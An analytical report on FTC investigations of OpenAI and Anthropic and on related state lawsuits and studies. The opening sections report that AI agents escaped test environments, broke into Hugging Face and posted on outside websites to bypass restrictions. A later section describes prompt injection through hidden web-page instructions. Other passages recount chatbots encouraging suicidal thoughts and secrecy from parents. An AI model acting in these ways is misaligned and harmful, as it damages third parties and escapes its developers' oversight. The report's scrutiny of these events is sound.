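On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This was the largest figure to emerge that autumn and the hardest to interpret. It came from unnamed sources and included failed attempts as well as successful ones, along with some tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

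The labs run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of bad behaviour produces a large total. If a lab ran 400,000 tests and found a problem in 5% of them, it would have 20,000 incidents, possibly without harming anyone outside the lab. Anthropic, for example, had just reported an experiment in which its Opus 5.5 model could complete the task only by escaping the test environment, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

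A person briefed on OpenAI's review gave Reuters a far lower figure of roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The two counts presumably use different definitions. The higher count is some evidence that agents often misbehave in tests, but it does not show that tens of thousands of break-ins occurred.

### What the companies' own reports leave out

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them. Their reports are fairly credible on the basic facts, because a company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own agents and the reports draw on internal logs that outsiders could not otherwise see. But the companies decide which incidents to look for, which to publish and how to describe them.

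In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective showed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported that the company had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks.

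OpenAI said it had classified the two cases differently. It considered the Hugging Face case a security incident and disclosed its role within a day of discovering it. It classed the wiki case as "misalignment", meaning the models had not behaved as intended, and thought it similar to behaviour it had already disclosed, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The distinction makes some sense, since posts on a dormant wiki do far less damage than stolen credentials, but it left OpenAI to decide whether the wiki's owner and the public needed to know.

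Independent researchers soon found that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). A week later, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and introduced a new process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In late July, the company had said that its models used other people's accounts in "a small number of cases." That may have been an honest description of what it had found by then, but it understated the scale of the problem.

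Outside reviewers can correct for this only if the company gives them enough access. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that the company had set the terms of METR and Redwood's review and given them data on only one week of the agents' activity (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). If so, the 91-page analysis is good evidence about that week but doesn't establish much about the months around it. The FTC's October demands could produce more complete evidence, because a company can't lawfully choose which of the requested documents to hand over.

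### Did the incidents cause the investigation?

The reports that the FTC opened its investigation before the Hugging Face breach, which Capelouto and Gold repeated, seem to rest on what one or two FTC officials told reporters on 30 September. They are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. The officials also had some reason to prefer this version, because it makes the FTC look far-sighted rather than merely reactive.

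If the officials are right, the investigation probably began between early June, the earliest date that could be called "summer", and the middle of July. No break-in of this kind by a lab's agents seems to have been public by then. The Medicare breach happened in June, but OpenAI's earliest known record of it is from August, and Anthropic did not find its own incidents until late July. So the other incidents probably did not prompt the investigation either.

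The start date may also be less definite than it seems. If the commissioners held no separate vote, an official who says that Ferguson "initiated" an investigation could mean a first conversation with staff or a decision to draft demands.

There is better evidence that the incidents changed an investigation already under way or in preparation. This evidence includes the official's remark to Reuters about urgency and the reported request for incident records in the October demands. A week before the investigation became public, Ferguson also suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks, BNN Bloomberg reported.

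The most likely explanation is that the FTC was already interested in the labs for other reasons, and that the incidents sped up its work and led it to ask about agents too. It might still have investigated OpenAI and Anthropic without the breach. This is a guess, because the FTC has not said what first concerned Ferguson.

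## The 2023 demand to OpenAI, known from a leaked document

In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand (CID) about ChatGPT and the company's other products built on large language models. The Washington Post published a partly redacted copy on 13 July. The demand is 20 pages long and contains 49 questions and requests for 17 categories of documents, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Anyone can read what FTC staff asked in 2023, but the 2026 demands remain secret and outsiders know them only from other people's descriptions.

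The copy that the Post published omits the part of the demand where the FTC defined "Large Language Model", as the law firm Alston & Bird noted. The missing definitions could widen or narrow some of the questions, but most are clear enough without them.

ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* calls the leak extraordinary because the FTC has a record of keeping such investigations secret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the leak "very disappointing" the same day, Search Engine Journal reported. He said OpenAI would work with the FTC and was confident it followed the law.

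An outside complaint may have prompted the investigation. Logan's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI on 30 March 2023 and added to its complaint on 10 July. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) reports that the FTC sent its demand that week. Staff are unlikely to have written 49 questions in a few days, so the March complaint is the more likely influence.

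### The two stated subjects

Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) quotes the two subjects that the FTC told OpenAI it was investigating. The first was whether the company had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices". The second was whether its conduct had been unfair or deceptive in ways "relating to risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". The FTC could therefore still allege unfairness, deception or both under Section 5 on either subject. According to Alston & Bird, the FTC also wanted to determine whether seeking money from OpenAI would be in the public interest.

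The FTC had handled privacy and data security cases before. Mintz cites its 2011 settlement with Facebook and a 2002 case in which the drug company Eli Lilly allegedly disclosed the email addresses of more than 600 people taking Prozac. The second subject, "risks of harm to consumers", was much broader. It could cover almost anything a chatbot does, and the FTC's only example was damage to a person's reputation. The questions give a better idea of what the staff had in mind.

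### Advertising, training data and false statements

The FTC asked for all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about its products' capabilities and accuracy. It also asked for the company's disclosures about risks and limitations, and any research into what consumers understood about the products. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz found this focus on marketing particularly striking. Staff could use these documents to look for ordinary deception, such as an advertisement that called ChatGPT reliable when the company's own research showed that users trusted it too much.

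The questions about training data covered the period since mid-2020, according to CIO Dive. The FTC asked how OpenAI had obtained the data, including whether it had copied the data from public websites or bought it. It also asked how the company had checked the data, what it did to remove personal information, and what part human reviewers played in training.

ArentFox Schiff's lawyers suggested a legal theory behind these questions. People post personal details on social media for a particular purpose, and the FTC might argue that using those details for a different purpose, to train a chatbot, is unfair or deceptive. If such a case had succeeded, it could have affected every company that trains models on text from the public internet.

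A simpler theory concerned OpenAI's own promises. The FTC asked how the company handled users' requests to delete their data or to opt out of its collection and use. If OpenAI offered these choices and then didn't honor them, the FTC could charge it with deception without reinterpreting the law.

These questions are relevant to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT images online. The images came from the company's training data, according to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026). The FTC had therefore already asked in 2023 how OpenAI handled this kind of data, but it seems to have been worried that a model would reveal personal information in an answer, not that an agent would upload a user's picture to another website.

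On reputational harm, the FTC asked how OpenAI tested its models for false, misleading or disparaging statements about real people, what complaints it had received and how it dealt with them. It also asked how OpenAI decided whether someone was a "public figure" and whether this changed how the model treated that person.

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and the chatbot invents a criminal conviction. The applicant may never have used the product and cannot avoid the injury, so the case would fit unfairness better than deception. The FTC was therefore already interested by 2023 in people who were not OpenAI's customers but might be injured by its models. The organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026 were in a similar position, though they were not individual consumers.

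### Safety checks before release

The FTC asked OpenAI to describe how it assessed risk and safety before releasing a new language model product. The question covered model safety in general, not just privacy or reputation.

Another question went further. OpenAI had published a system card, a report on a model's risks and the company's tests of them, for its GPT-4 model in March 2023. The FTC asked for complaints about specific cases in which OpenAI's models had caused any of the "safety challenges" in that report. ArentFox Schiff's list of these challenges includes:

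- false answers that seem believable, and users' overreliance on them
- hateful or violent content, bias and disinformation
- help with conventional and unconventional weapons
- help with cyberattacks, including finding and exploiting security flaws
- job losses and lower wages.

The system card also discussed "risky emergent behaviors", such as a model pursuing goals that nobody had given it. It described early tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The 2023 demand would therefore have covered a complaint about an AI agent that escaped its developer's control. The group that ran the tests later became METR, which the FTC reportedly plans to question in the 2026 investigation.

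The FTC asked only for complaints that OpenAI had received, and few people had probably complained about runaway agents by July 2023. The question also borrowed OpenAI's list of risks, which was an easy way for staff to cover many risks at once. The question is good evidence that the FTC wanted to learn about model safety in general, but weak evidence that anyone there was worried about autonomous agents in particular.

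ArentFox Schiff's lawyers thought the FTC asked its safety questions both to educate itself about a new technology and to find evidence for a possible case, such as internal records that contradicted OpenAI's public statements. They also thought the FTC might hold a company liable for supplying the means if its tool made data breaches easy for many people, a theory in which a person still uses the tool to do the damage.

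### The data leak, prompt injection and plugins

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations and some payment information. The FTC asked how many people this had affected, what kinds of information it had exposed and how OpenAI had responded. ArentFox Schiff and Alston & Bird both date the leak to March 2020, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. Since both firms made the same mistake, the error may come from the demand itself.

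The FTC also asked about any other security incidents and all known cases of "prompt injection", including failed attempts. ArentFox Schiff describes prompt injection as an unauthorised attempt to get past a model's filters, make it ignore earlier instructions or make it do things its developers did not intend. For example, an attacker might hide text in a web page instructing any AI model that reads it to send the user's private messages to a stranger. The FTC asked how OpenAI detected and prevented such attacks.

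The last large group of questions concerned connections to other companies' software. An API (application programming interface) lets another company build OpenAI's models into its own products. Plugins, which OpenAI had introduced that spring, let ChatGPT use outside services, for instance to search for flights. The FTC asked:

- how OpenAI assessed the risk that these connections would expose personal information
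- what security measures it required of the other companies
- how it tested and audited plugins
- whether it limited customers' ability to modify its models in ways that put users' data at risk.

Logan saw these questions as a sign that the FTC might hold OpenAI responsible for what other companies did with its models. The questions were timely because less than a week earlier OpenAI had announced that all paying API customers would be able to use GPT-4.

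By 2023, FTC staff had thus already recognised that a model connected to outside tools could do more damage than one that only writes text. But the danger they described was a leak of users' personal information, caused by an attacker or a careless business partner. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents were the attackers and another company was the victim. The 2023 questions about prompt injection would not have covered this breach well, because nothing suggests that an outsider had tricked the agents.

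The question about safety checks is more relevant to the breach. In 2023, the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI tested its models thoroughly enough before releasing them to customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out while the company was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. But because the test itself created the danger, a company with a very thorough testing programme could have answered the 2023 question well and still had such a breach.

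### How the 2026 demands differ

| | July 2023 demand | October 2026 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 published pages, with the definitions missing | More than 50 pages each, according to one anonymous source |
| Known recipients | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Type of harm | Misuse or exposure of personal data, false statements about people, a wide range of "safety challenges" | Possible consumer protection violations; the reported requests cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy |
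| Testimony | No known demand | Separate demands to Anthropic executives and to people at other AI companies |
| Basis for what is known | Most of the text | FTC statements, an anonymous source and Anthropic's securities filing |

The difference in length is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2023 page count leaves out the definitions, while the 2026 count presumably covers the whole document. CIO Dive also notes that each of the 49 questions in 2023 had several parts. The 2026 demands may well be more thorough, but the page counts alone are poor evidence of that.

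The wider set of recipients is a clearer change. The 2023 demand went only to OpenAI, while the FTC describes the 2026 investigation as covering OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The wider scope could reflect a broader concern, but the market has also changed. OpenAI was the natural place to start in July 2023 because ChatGPT was by far the best-known chatbot and the company had just had a public data leak.

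The FTC has hardly changed its wording on the type of harm. In September 2026 it said it was investigating dangers that AI companies' technology may pose to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). That is very close to the second subject of the 2023 demand. Each of the four reported topics of the October demands also has a counterpart in 2023. Judging by these topics alone, outsiders could reasonably take the 2026 document for a longer version of the earlier one.

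The case for a real change therefore rests mostly on what happened between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, a request for records of security incidents would have produced an account of a software bug and perhaps some attempted prompt injections. The same request in October 2026 should produce records of agents that hacked other organisations, unless the FTC defined "security incident" narrowly. A New York Times source cited by Deutscher said the FTC would "probably" look at whether rogue agents had harmed consumers.

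In 2026, the FTC moved quickly to testimony, demanding it from executives within two weeks of the document demands. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to executives. The agency may also have sought testimony in the earlier investigation, since the public saw only the first step in 2023. The FTC could have questioned OpenAI's executives a year later without the public finding out.

Both investigations also came at about the time of a voluntary agreement with the White House. Soon after the 2023 demand, OpenAI, Anthropic and five other companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for risks, including cyber threats, and publicly report the models' limitations. Alston & Bird pointed out that the FTC might treat a broken promise of this kind as unfair or deceptive. If it does, Anthropic has since 2023 been making promises that the FTC could enforce, though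 it is not known to have received a demand that year.

### Senator Cruz's objection

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised a detailed legal objection to the 2023 demand. In a letter to FTC chair Lina Khan dated 11 September 2023, he argued that Congress had never explicitly authorised the FTC to police AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). Cruz alone signed the letter, so it does not represent the committee's position. He disclosed that it was drafted with help from ChatGPT.

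Cruz accepted that the FTC could sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but objected to regulating the design of AI systems before anyone had used them to break the law. Cruz compared this to regulating the design of mobile phones in order to enforce the do-not-call registry, the US list of people who do not want sales calls. In Cruz's view, the FTC had traditionally pursued the harm caused by a product's use, and AI code could not violate Section 5 by itself.

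Cruz's second argument concerned free speech. The FTC had asked about the languages and types of content in OpenAI's training data, and about harms such as disinformation. Cruz thought this would lead the agency to police constitutionally protected speech. He also complained in the letter that the questions about prompt injection would make OpenAI "snitch on users" who had found ways around ChatGPT's rules.

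Cruz asked the FTC to answer eight questions by 25 September, including how the document had leaked, whether the commissioners had voted on it and, if not, which omnibus resolution had authorised it. No direct reply from the FTC appears to be public, so the legal authority for the 2023 demand is still uncertain.

In April 2023, the FTC and three other federal bodies stated that their existing legal powers "apply to the use of automated systems", according to Mintz. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes an FTC blog post: "There is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". In a summary of its AI work, the FTC (2025) compared AI with radio and the internet, earlier technologies to which it had adapted its methods of protecting consumers.

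The FTC has the better argument on its basic authority. Section 5's ban covers practices "in or affecting commerce" and names no technology, so Congress did not have to mention AI for it to apply to an AI company. The distinction between use and design is also less clear than Cruz suggested. The FTC has brought scores of cases over poor data security, according to ArentFox Schiff, and those cases are largely about how a company built and protected its systems.

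Cruz also seems to have asked for more evidence than the law requires at this stage. The letter correctly says that the FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient of a CID has relevant evidence. But it also asks whether the agency had reason to believe that OpenAI had *violated* Section 5, which is the standard for a complaint.

The speech argument is stronger. It is hard to see how the languages in a training set could injure a consumer, and an FTC order restricting which opinions OpenAI's models may express would raise serious constitutional problems. But the speech argument matters much less for the 2026 incidents, because breaking into a computer system is not protected speech. Cruz's objection to regulating design is more relevant to them, because an order requiring safer agents would necessarily affect how a lab builds and tests its models.

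Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman in January 2025, shared some of Cruz's view. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) reports that he had argued as a commissioner that the FTC had no authority to regulate AI, and that he repeated this to a House committee in May 2025. Ferguson has since opened the 2026 investigation. This is consistent with his earlier statements if he meant that the FTC cannot write general rules for AI but can enforce Section 5 against AI companies, as it does against other companies.

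### No public outcome

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a complaint, a consent order or a closing letter in its 2023 investigation of OpenAI. The FTC normally publishes complaints and consent orders, so the investigation probably produced neither. The FTC may still have closed the investigation, since it can do so without telling the public.

In October 2024, fifteen months after the demand, the privacy group EPIC (2024) filed its own complaint asking the FTC to act against OpenAI. The Democratic majority that had begun the investigation lost control of the agency in January 2025. That month, the majority referred a complaint about Snap's "My AI" chatbot to the Justice Department over Ferguson's opposition, according to Bloomberg Law. The outgoing commissioners were therefore willing to act on a chatbot, but they took no public step against OpenAI. This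 suggests that the staff had no case ready, though they might have had one that the commissioners did not want to bring.

If the investigation was still open in July 2025, it fell within the AI Action Plan's review of Biden-era cases, meant to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Samuel Levine, who had led the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Biden, predicted that any company with a lawyer could argue that being under investigation was such a burden. There is no public sign that OpenAI argued this, or that the FTC closed the case on those grounds.

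The FTC may also have left the investigation open without doing much more on it, or merged it into the 2026 one. The subjects overlap, but the FTC's spokesperson said the 2026 investigation began that summer, which suggests it is new. Even so, the staff may still have whatever records OpenAI turned over in 2023. Those records would be of little help with the agents' break-ins, which came years later, but they could show what OpenAI knew about the personal information in its training data.

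The 2023 investigation did not lead to a consent order against OpenAI. If the FTC now finds that the company has violated Section 5, it therefore cannot seek civil penalties for breach of an order from that investigation.

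## The studies of AI partnerships and companion chatbots

Besides its 2023 investigation of OpenAI, which had no public outcome, the FTC questioned AI companies in two studies under Section 6(b), which allows it to demand information for research. The first began in January 2024 and concerned investments and contracts between AI developers and much larger technology companies. The second began in September 2025 and concerned chatbots that act as companions, especially to children. OpenAI received orders in both studies, and Anthropic only in the first. The FTC named the recipients and published a sample order for each study, so its questions are public.

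### The partnerships study

In January 2024, when the Democrat Lina Khan chaired the FTC, the commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic. Khan said in the announcement that the study would shed light on whether such partnerships "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition".

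The FTC asked for the partnership agreements, the strategy behind them and any analysis of their effect on competition. It also asked how the partnerships affected decisions about new product releases. Those decisions matter for safety because they include judging whether a model is ready. But the FTC listed them beside governance and oversight rights, which suggests that it mainly wanted to know how much control the investors had.

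The FTC's technology staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had committed $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion to Anthropic. The investors received significant stakes in the developers and rights to some of their revenue. Some deals also gave an investor exclusive or preferential treatment, or a right to be consulted.

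The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's own cloud services, the rented computing power they use to train and run models. For example, if an investor put in $1 billion and the developer had to spend $600 million of it on the investor's cloud, the investor would get that $600 million back as sales. The staff called this "circular spending" and thought investors might use it to limit their possible losses.

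Developers also got computing power at a discount, and investors got access to some of the developers' intellectual property and to data on their finances and their models' performance. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build AI models, so the staff worried that the three companies could use this information to compete with the developers they had funded. The staff also thought the deals might leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, and make it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to change cloud providers.

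The staff warned that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chairman days later, supported publication but dissented in part. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) told readers to skip the chapter on possible effects or read it with "tremendous skepticism", because he thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. His point about the evidence is fair, although the staff had presented those effects only as "areas to watch".

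The study shows that both OpenAI and Anthropic had received compulsory FTC orders well before the 2026 investigation, though it has little to do with the safety of AI agents. At the time, Ferguson thought that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to stop those companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic might need the FTC's protection.

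### The complaint about Snap's chatbot

The day before Ferguson's partial dissent, the FTC's Democratic majority took a much stronger step by announcing that it had referred a complaint about the chatbot My AI to the Justice Department. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched the chatbot in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025).

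The complaint is still secret. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) says only that the complaint concerns My AI and its alleged "risks and harms" to young users. FTC staff first checked whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement, then looked into possible new violations of the FTC Act. The commissioners concluded that they had reason to believe Snap was violating the law or was about to. They have not publicly reached that conclusion about any lab in the 2023 or 2026 investigations.

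The FTC must refer a case to the Justice Department when a company has violated a settlement or when the agency wants civil penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025). The majority therefore probably wanted to fine Snap, and the 2014 settlement may have allowed it to. Bloomberg Law described the case as a potential child privacy lawsuit, but the complaint must also have alleged unfairness or deception, because Ferguson objected to how it applied Section 5.

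All three Democrats voted for the referral. The FTC recorded Ferguson and fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak as absent from the vote to announce the referral. Ferguson called the closed meeting "farcical". In a separate *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he accused the outgoing administration of forcing through an unpopular agenda in its last hours.

In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), Ferguson wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment". He could not explain further while the complaint was secret, but promised a more detailed statement if the Justice Department filed it. His First Amendment argument was presumably that a chatbot's answers are speech. Snap also rejected the complaint, telling ConsumerAffairs that it rested on inaccuracies.

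The Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint, and Ferguson does not appear to have published the statement he promised. The FTC normally keeps referrals secret but said it announced this one in the public interest. The majority may also have expected the new administration to drop the case and wanted the public to know about it.

### Why the FTC studied companion chatbots

Eight months later, when Ferguson was chairman, the FTC sent Snap an order about its chatbot, this time for research. In September 2025 the three remaining commissioners, all Republicans, voted 3–0 to question seven companies about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters.

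The study followed reports of teenagers who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI character. Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025, and a lawsuit filed that August alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) opens with Raine's death and describes it as "not an outlier".

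These cases do not show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, or whether either teenager would have lived if they had not used one. In 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide, so no court ruled in those cases on what caused the deaths. Meador treated the accounts as allegations and cited the uncertainty as a reason for the study.

Commissioner Meador also cited news reports of chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, and of internal Meta guidance that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with them. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) mentioned reports that employees might have warned companies that they were not doing enough to protect young users. Holyoak had publicly called for a study of companion chatbots that spring.

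The commissioners still wanted to avoid holding back the industry. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* said that the agency must give AI "the room to innovate" while remaining a "vigilant competition watchman and protector of consumers". Ferguson had used "vigilant competition watchman" in his partial dissent in January, but without "and protector of consumers". The addition suits a study of harm to children and is too small to show much about his wider views.

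### What the FTC asked about companions

The FTC's sample *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered requests, most with several parts. It gave companies 45 days to respond and generally covered the period since January 2022. An official of each company had to swear to the answers.

The FTC defined a companion product as a program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. That definition covers ChatGPT and most other general-purpose chatbots, as well as apps sold as virtual friends.

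Several requests concerned how companies tested for harm. For each product, the FTC asked what the company had tested before release, what results it considered acceptable and who had approved the release, by job title. It asked which safeguards the company had considered, which ones it had rejected and why. It also asked for details of every answer that the company had linked to an adverse effect, including the user's age group and what the company did about it. Another request covered concerns raised by employees and contractors, so a complete response would show whether the company had ignored them.

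The FTC asked unusually specific questions about characters. It requested the 100 most popular characters in each age group and the system prompts of the 25 most popular. System prompts are instructions, usually hidden from the user, that can give a character its personality and limits. With these prompts, staff could check whether a company had designed a character to be flirtatious or had merely failed to stop users from making it so. The FTC also asked what companies had told the public about characters that posed as licensed professionals, such as therapists.

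The FTC asked for each product's monthly revenue by age group and for any plans to make chats longer or more frequent. It also asked how many minutes users spent chatting, including the 95th percentile, which would show how long the heaviest users stayed. A company that earns more from longer chats has a reason to build characters that are hard to leave. This information could help FTC staff find out whether any company had done so.

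The remaining questions dealt mainly with children and personal data. The FTC asked:

- how companies checked users' ages, and what they did when a user seemed to be a child
- how they decided whether to allow sexual conversations with minors
- what personal information they collected or inferred from chats
- how long they kept this information after a user asked them to delete it
- who could see it, and to whom they sold it.

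The FTC also told companies to inform staff if they had already provided the same information in response to an earlier 6(b) order or CID. OpenAI could therefore have pointed to its answers from the 2023 investigation. This instruction suggests that FTC staff expected to reuse old answers, and they might also reuse companies' answers to the study in the 2026 investigation.

### No report or case yet

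As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report on companion chatbots or brought a case as a result of the study. That June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that companies were cooperating, that data was arriving and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years. He had kept the list of recipients short because he didn't want to describe an industry that had changed completely since the study began.

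Ferguson also said he had not sued anyone over companion chatbots because he wanted to understand the products, then work out what consumers expected of them, before judging whether companies had misrepresented them. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement", he told MLex. This approach makes a mistaken lawsuit less likely but leaves the products on the market in the meantime. By the time of the interview, MLex had counted at least 20 wrongful death lawsuits over AI companies' products.

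When the study began, Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* predicted that little might change unless the FTC targeted a specific company's behaviour. Companies did add protections for teenagers, but the study was probably not the main reason. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had announced some of these measures before it began, and they also faced lawsuits from parents.

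Character.AI, one of the seven recipients, sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and arranged to auction its assets, including its users' chats, on 1 December. The first bidder offered $10 million for the data, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions tried to block the sale. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

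Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the attorneys general also said Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told the user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because the company may have had no right to some of the data.

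The FTC had warned in its 2025 resolution that children might confide in companion chatbots and that companies might then sell what they learned. It also ordered Character Technologies to say who bought its users' data. The FTC might therefore already have the company's sworn account of its data practices, but the states led the public opposition to the sale.

### How the companion study differs from the 2026 investigation

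The companion study shows that the FTC was investigating the safety of AI products in detail a year before the 2026 investigation became public. Many of its questions would also be useful in an investigation of AI agents. For example, the companion order requested information about employees' concerns and rejected safeguards. A similar request could reveal who at OpenAI knew about the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

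However, the study was about a different kind of harm. A companion chatbot can hurt its user through conversation, by encouraging self-harm or drawing out secrets that the company then sells. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which was not using them at the time, by breaking into its systems.

Parts of the companion order, read literally, could cover an agent's misbehaviour. The FTC defined a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect connected with a product's answers, use, design or software, and the victim did not have to be a user. But the order applied only to companion products, and many of its questions concerned age groups, popular characters and the length of chats, so FTC staff are very unlikely to have had break-ins by agents in mind.

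The choice of companies is also indirect evidence that the 2026 investigation is about something other than companions, though not necessarily about agents. The FTC left Anthropic out of the companion study, probably because its products are better known among programmers and businesses than among teenagers seeking companionship. In 2026, however, Anthropic was one of the first two companies to receive a demand for documents. If the FTC had only wanted to turn its research on companions into a case, Character.AI, Meta or Snap would have been more obvious places to start.

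The purposes also differ, since the companion study was research, whereas in 2026 the FTC is investigating whether companies broke the law. Ferguson told MLex in June that he wanted to understand chatbots before suing their makers, but within about three months he opened an investigation of the labs without first ordering a study of agents. He may have thought the break-ins were too urgent for a study that could take years. The difference is limited, though, because the FTC is still gathering facts and has not sued any of the labs.

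The FTC's own documents also don't sharply separate research from enforcement. The companion resolution authorises "any and all compulsory process" and cites the section of the FTC Act that provides for CIDs, so staff could presumably use it to send CIDs to companion companies without another vote. Meador wrote that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later investigations found violations.

The resolution covers companies' "advertising, safety, and data handling practices", which closely match the reported topics of the October 2026 demands. It could be the legal basis for them, since Anthropic's Claude chatbot seems to fit the FTC's broad definition of a companion. But the omnibus AI resolution of November 2023 is more likely, because the FTC wrote it for investigations rather than a study.

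### State lawsuits over chatbot safety

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and some sued while the FTC was still collecting answers. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleged that the chatbot had given dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. Ferguson told MLex that he had "respect" for the lawsuit, but did not bring a similar one.

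Less than two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that several states had sent it a subpoena about the safety of ChatGPT's users. Condon could not find out which states were involved because none of the dozen attorneys general he contacted had replied (*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect users.

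On 14 October, the day the FTC issued its document demands, eight more states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in eight state courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Some Republican officials therefore do not share Ferguson's caution about suing over chatbots.

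The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and then abused that trust. They say the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents.

OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But the states doubted that the new version was any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of its protections did not work as intended.

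Coordinated state lawsuits can produce large settlements. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolving claims by nearly every state. The coalition against OpenAI is much smaller, and its claims about a chatbot's answers may raise different legal questions.

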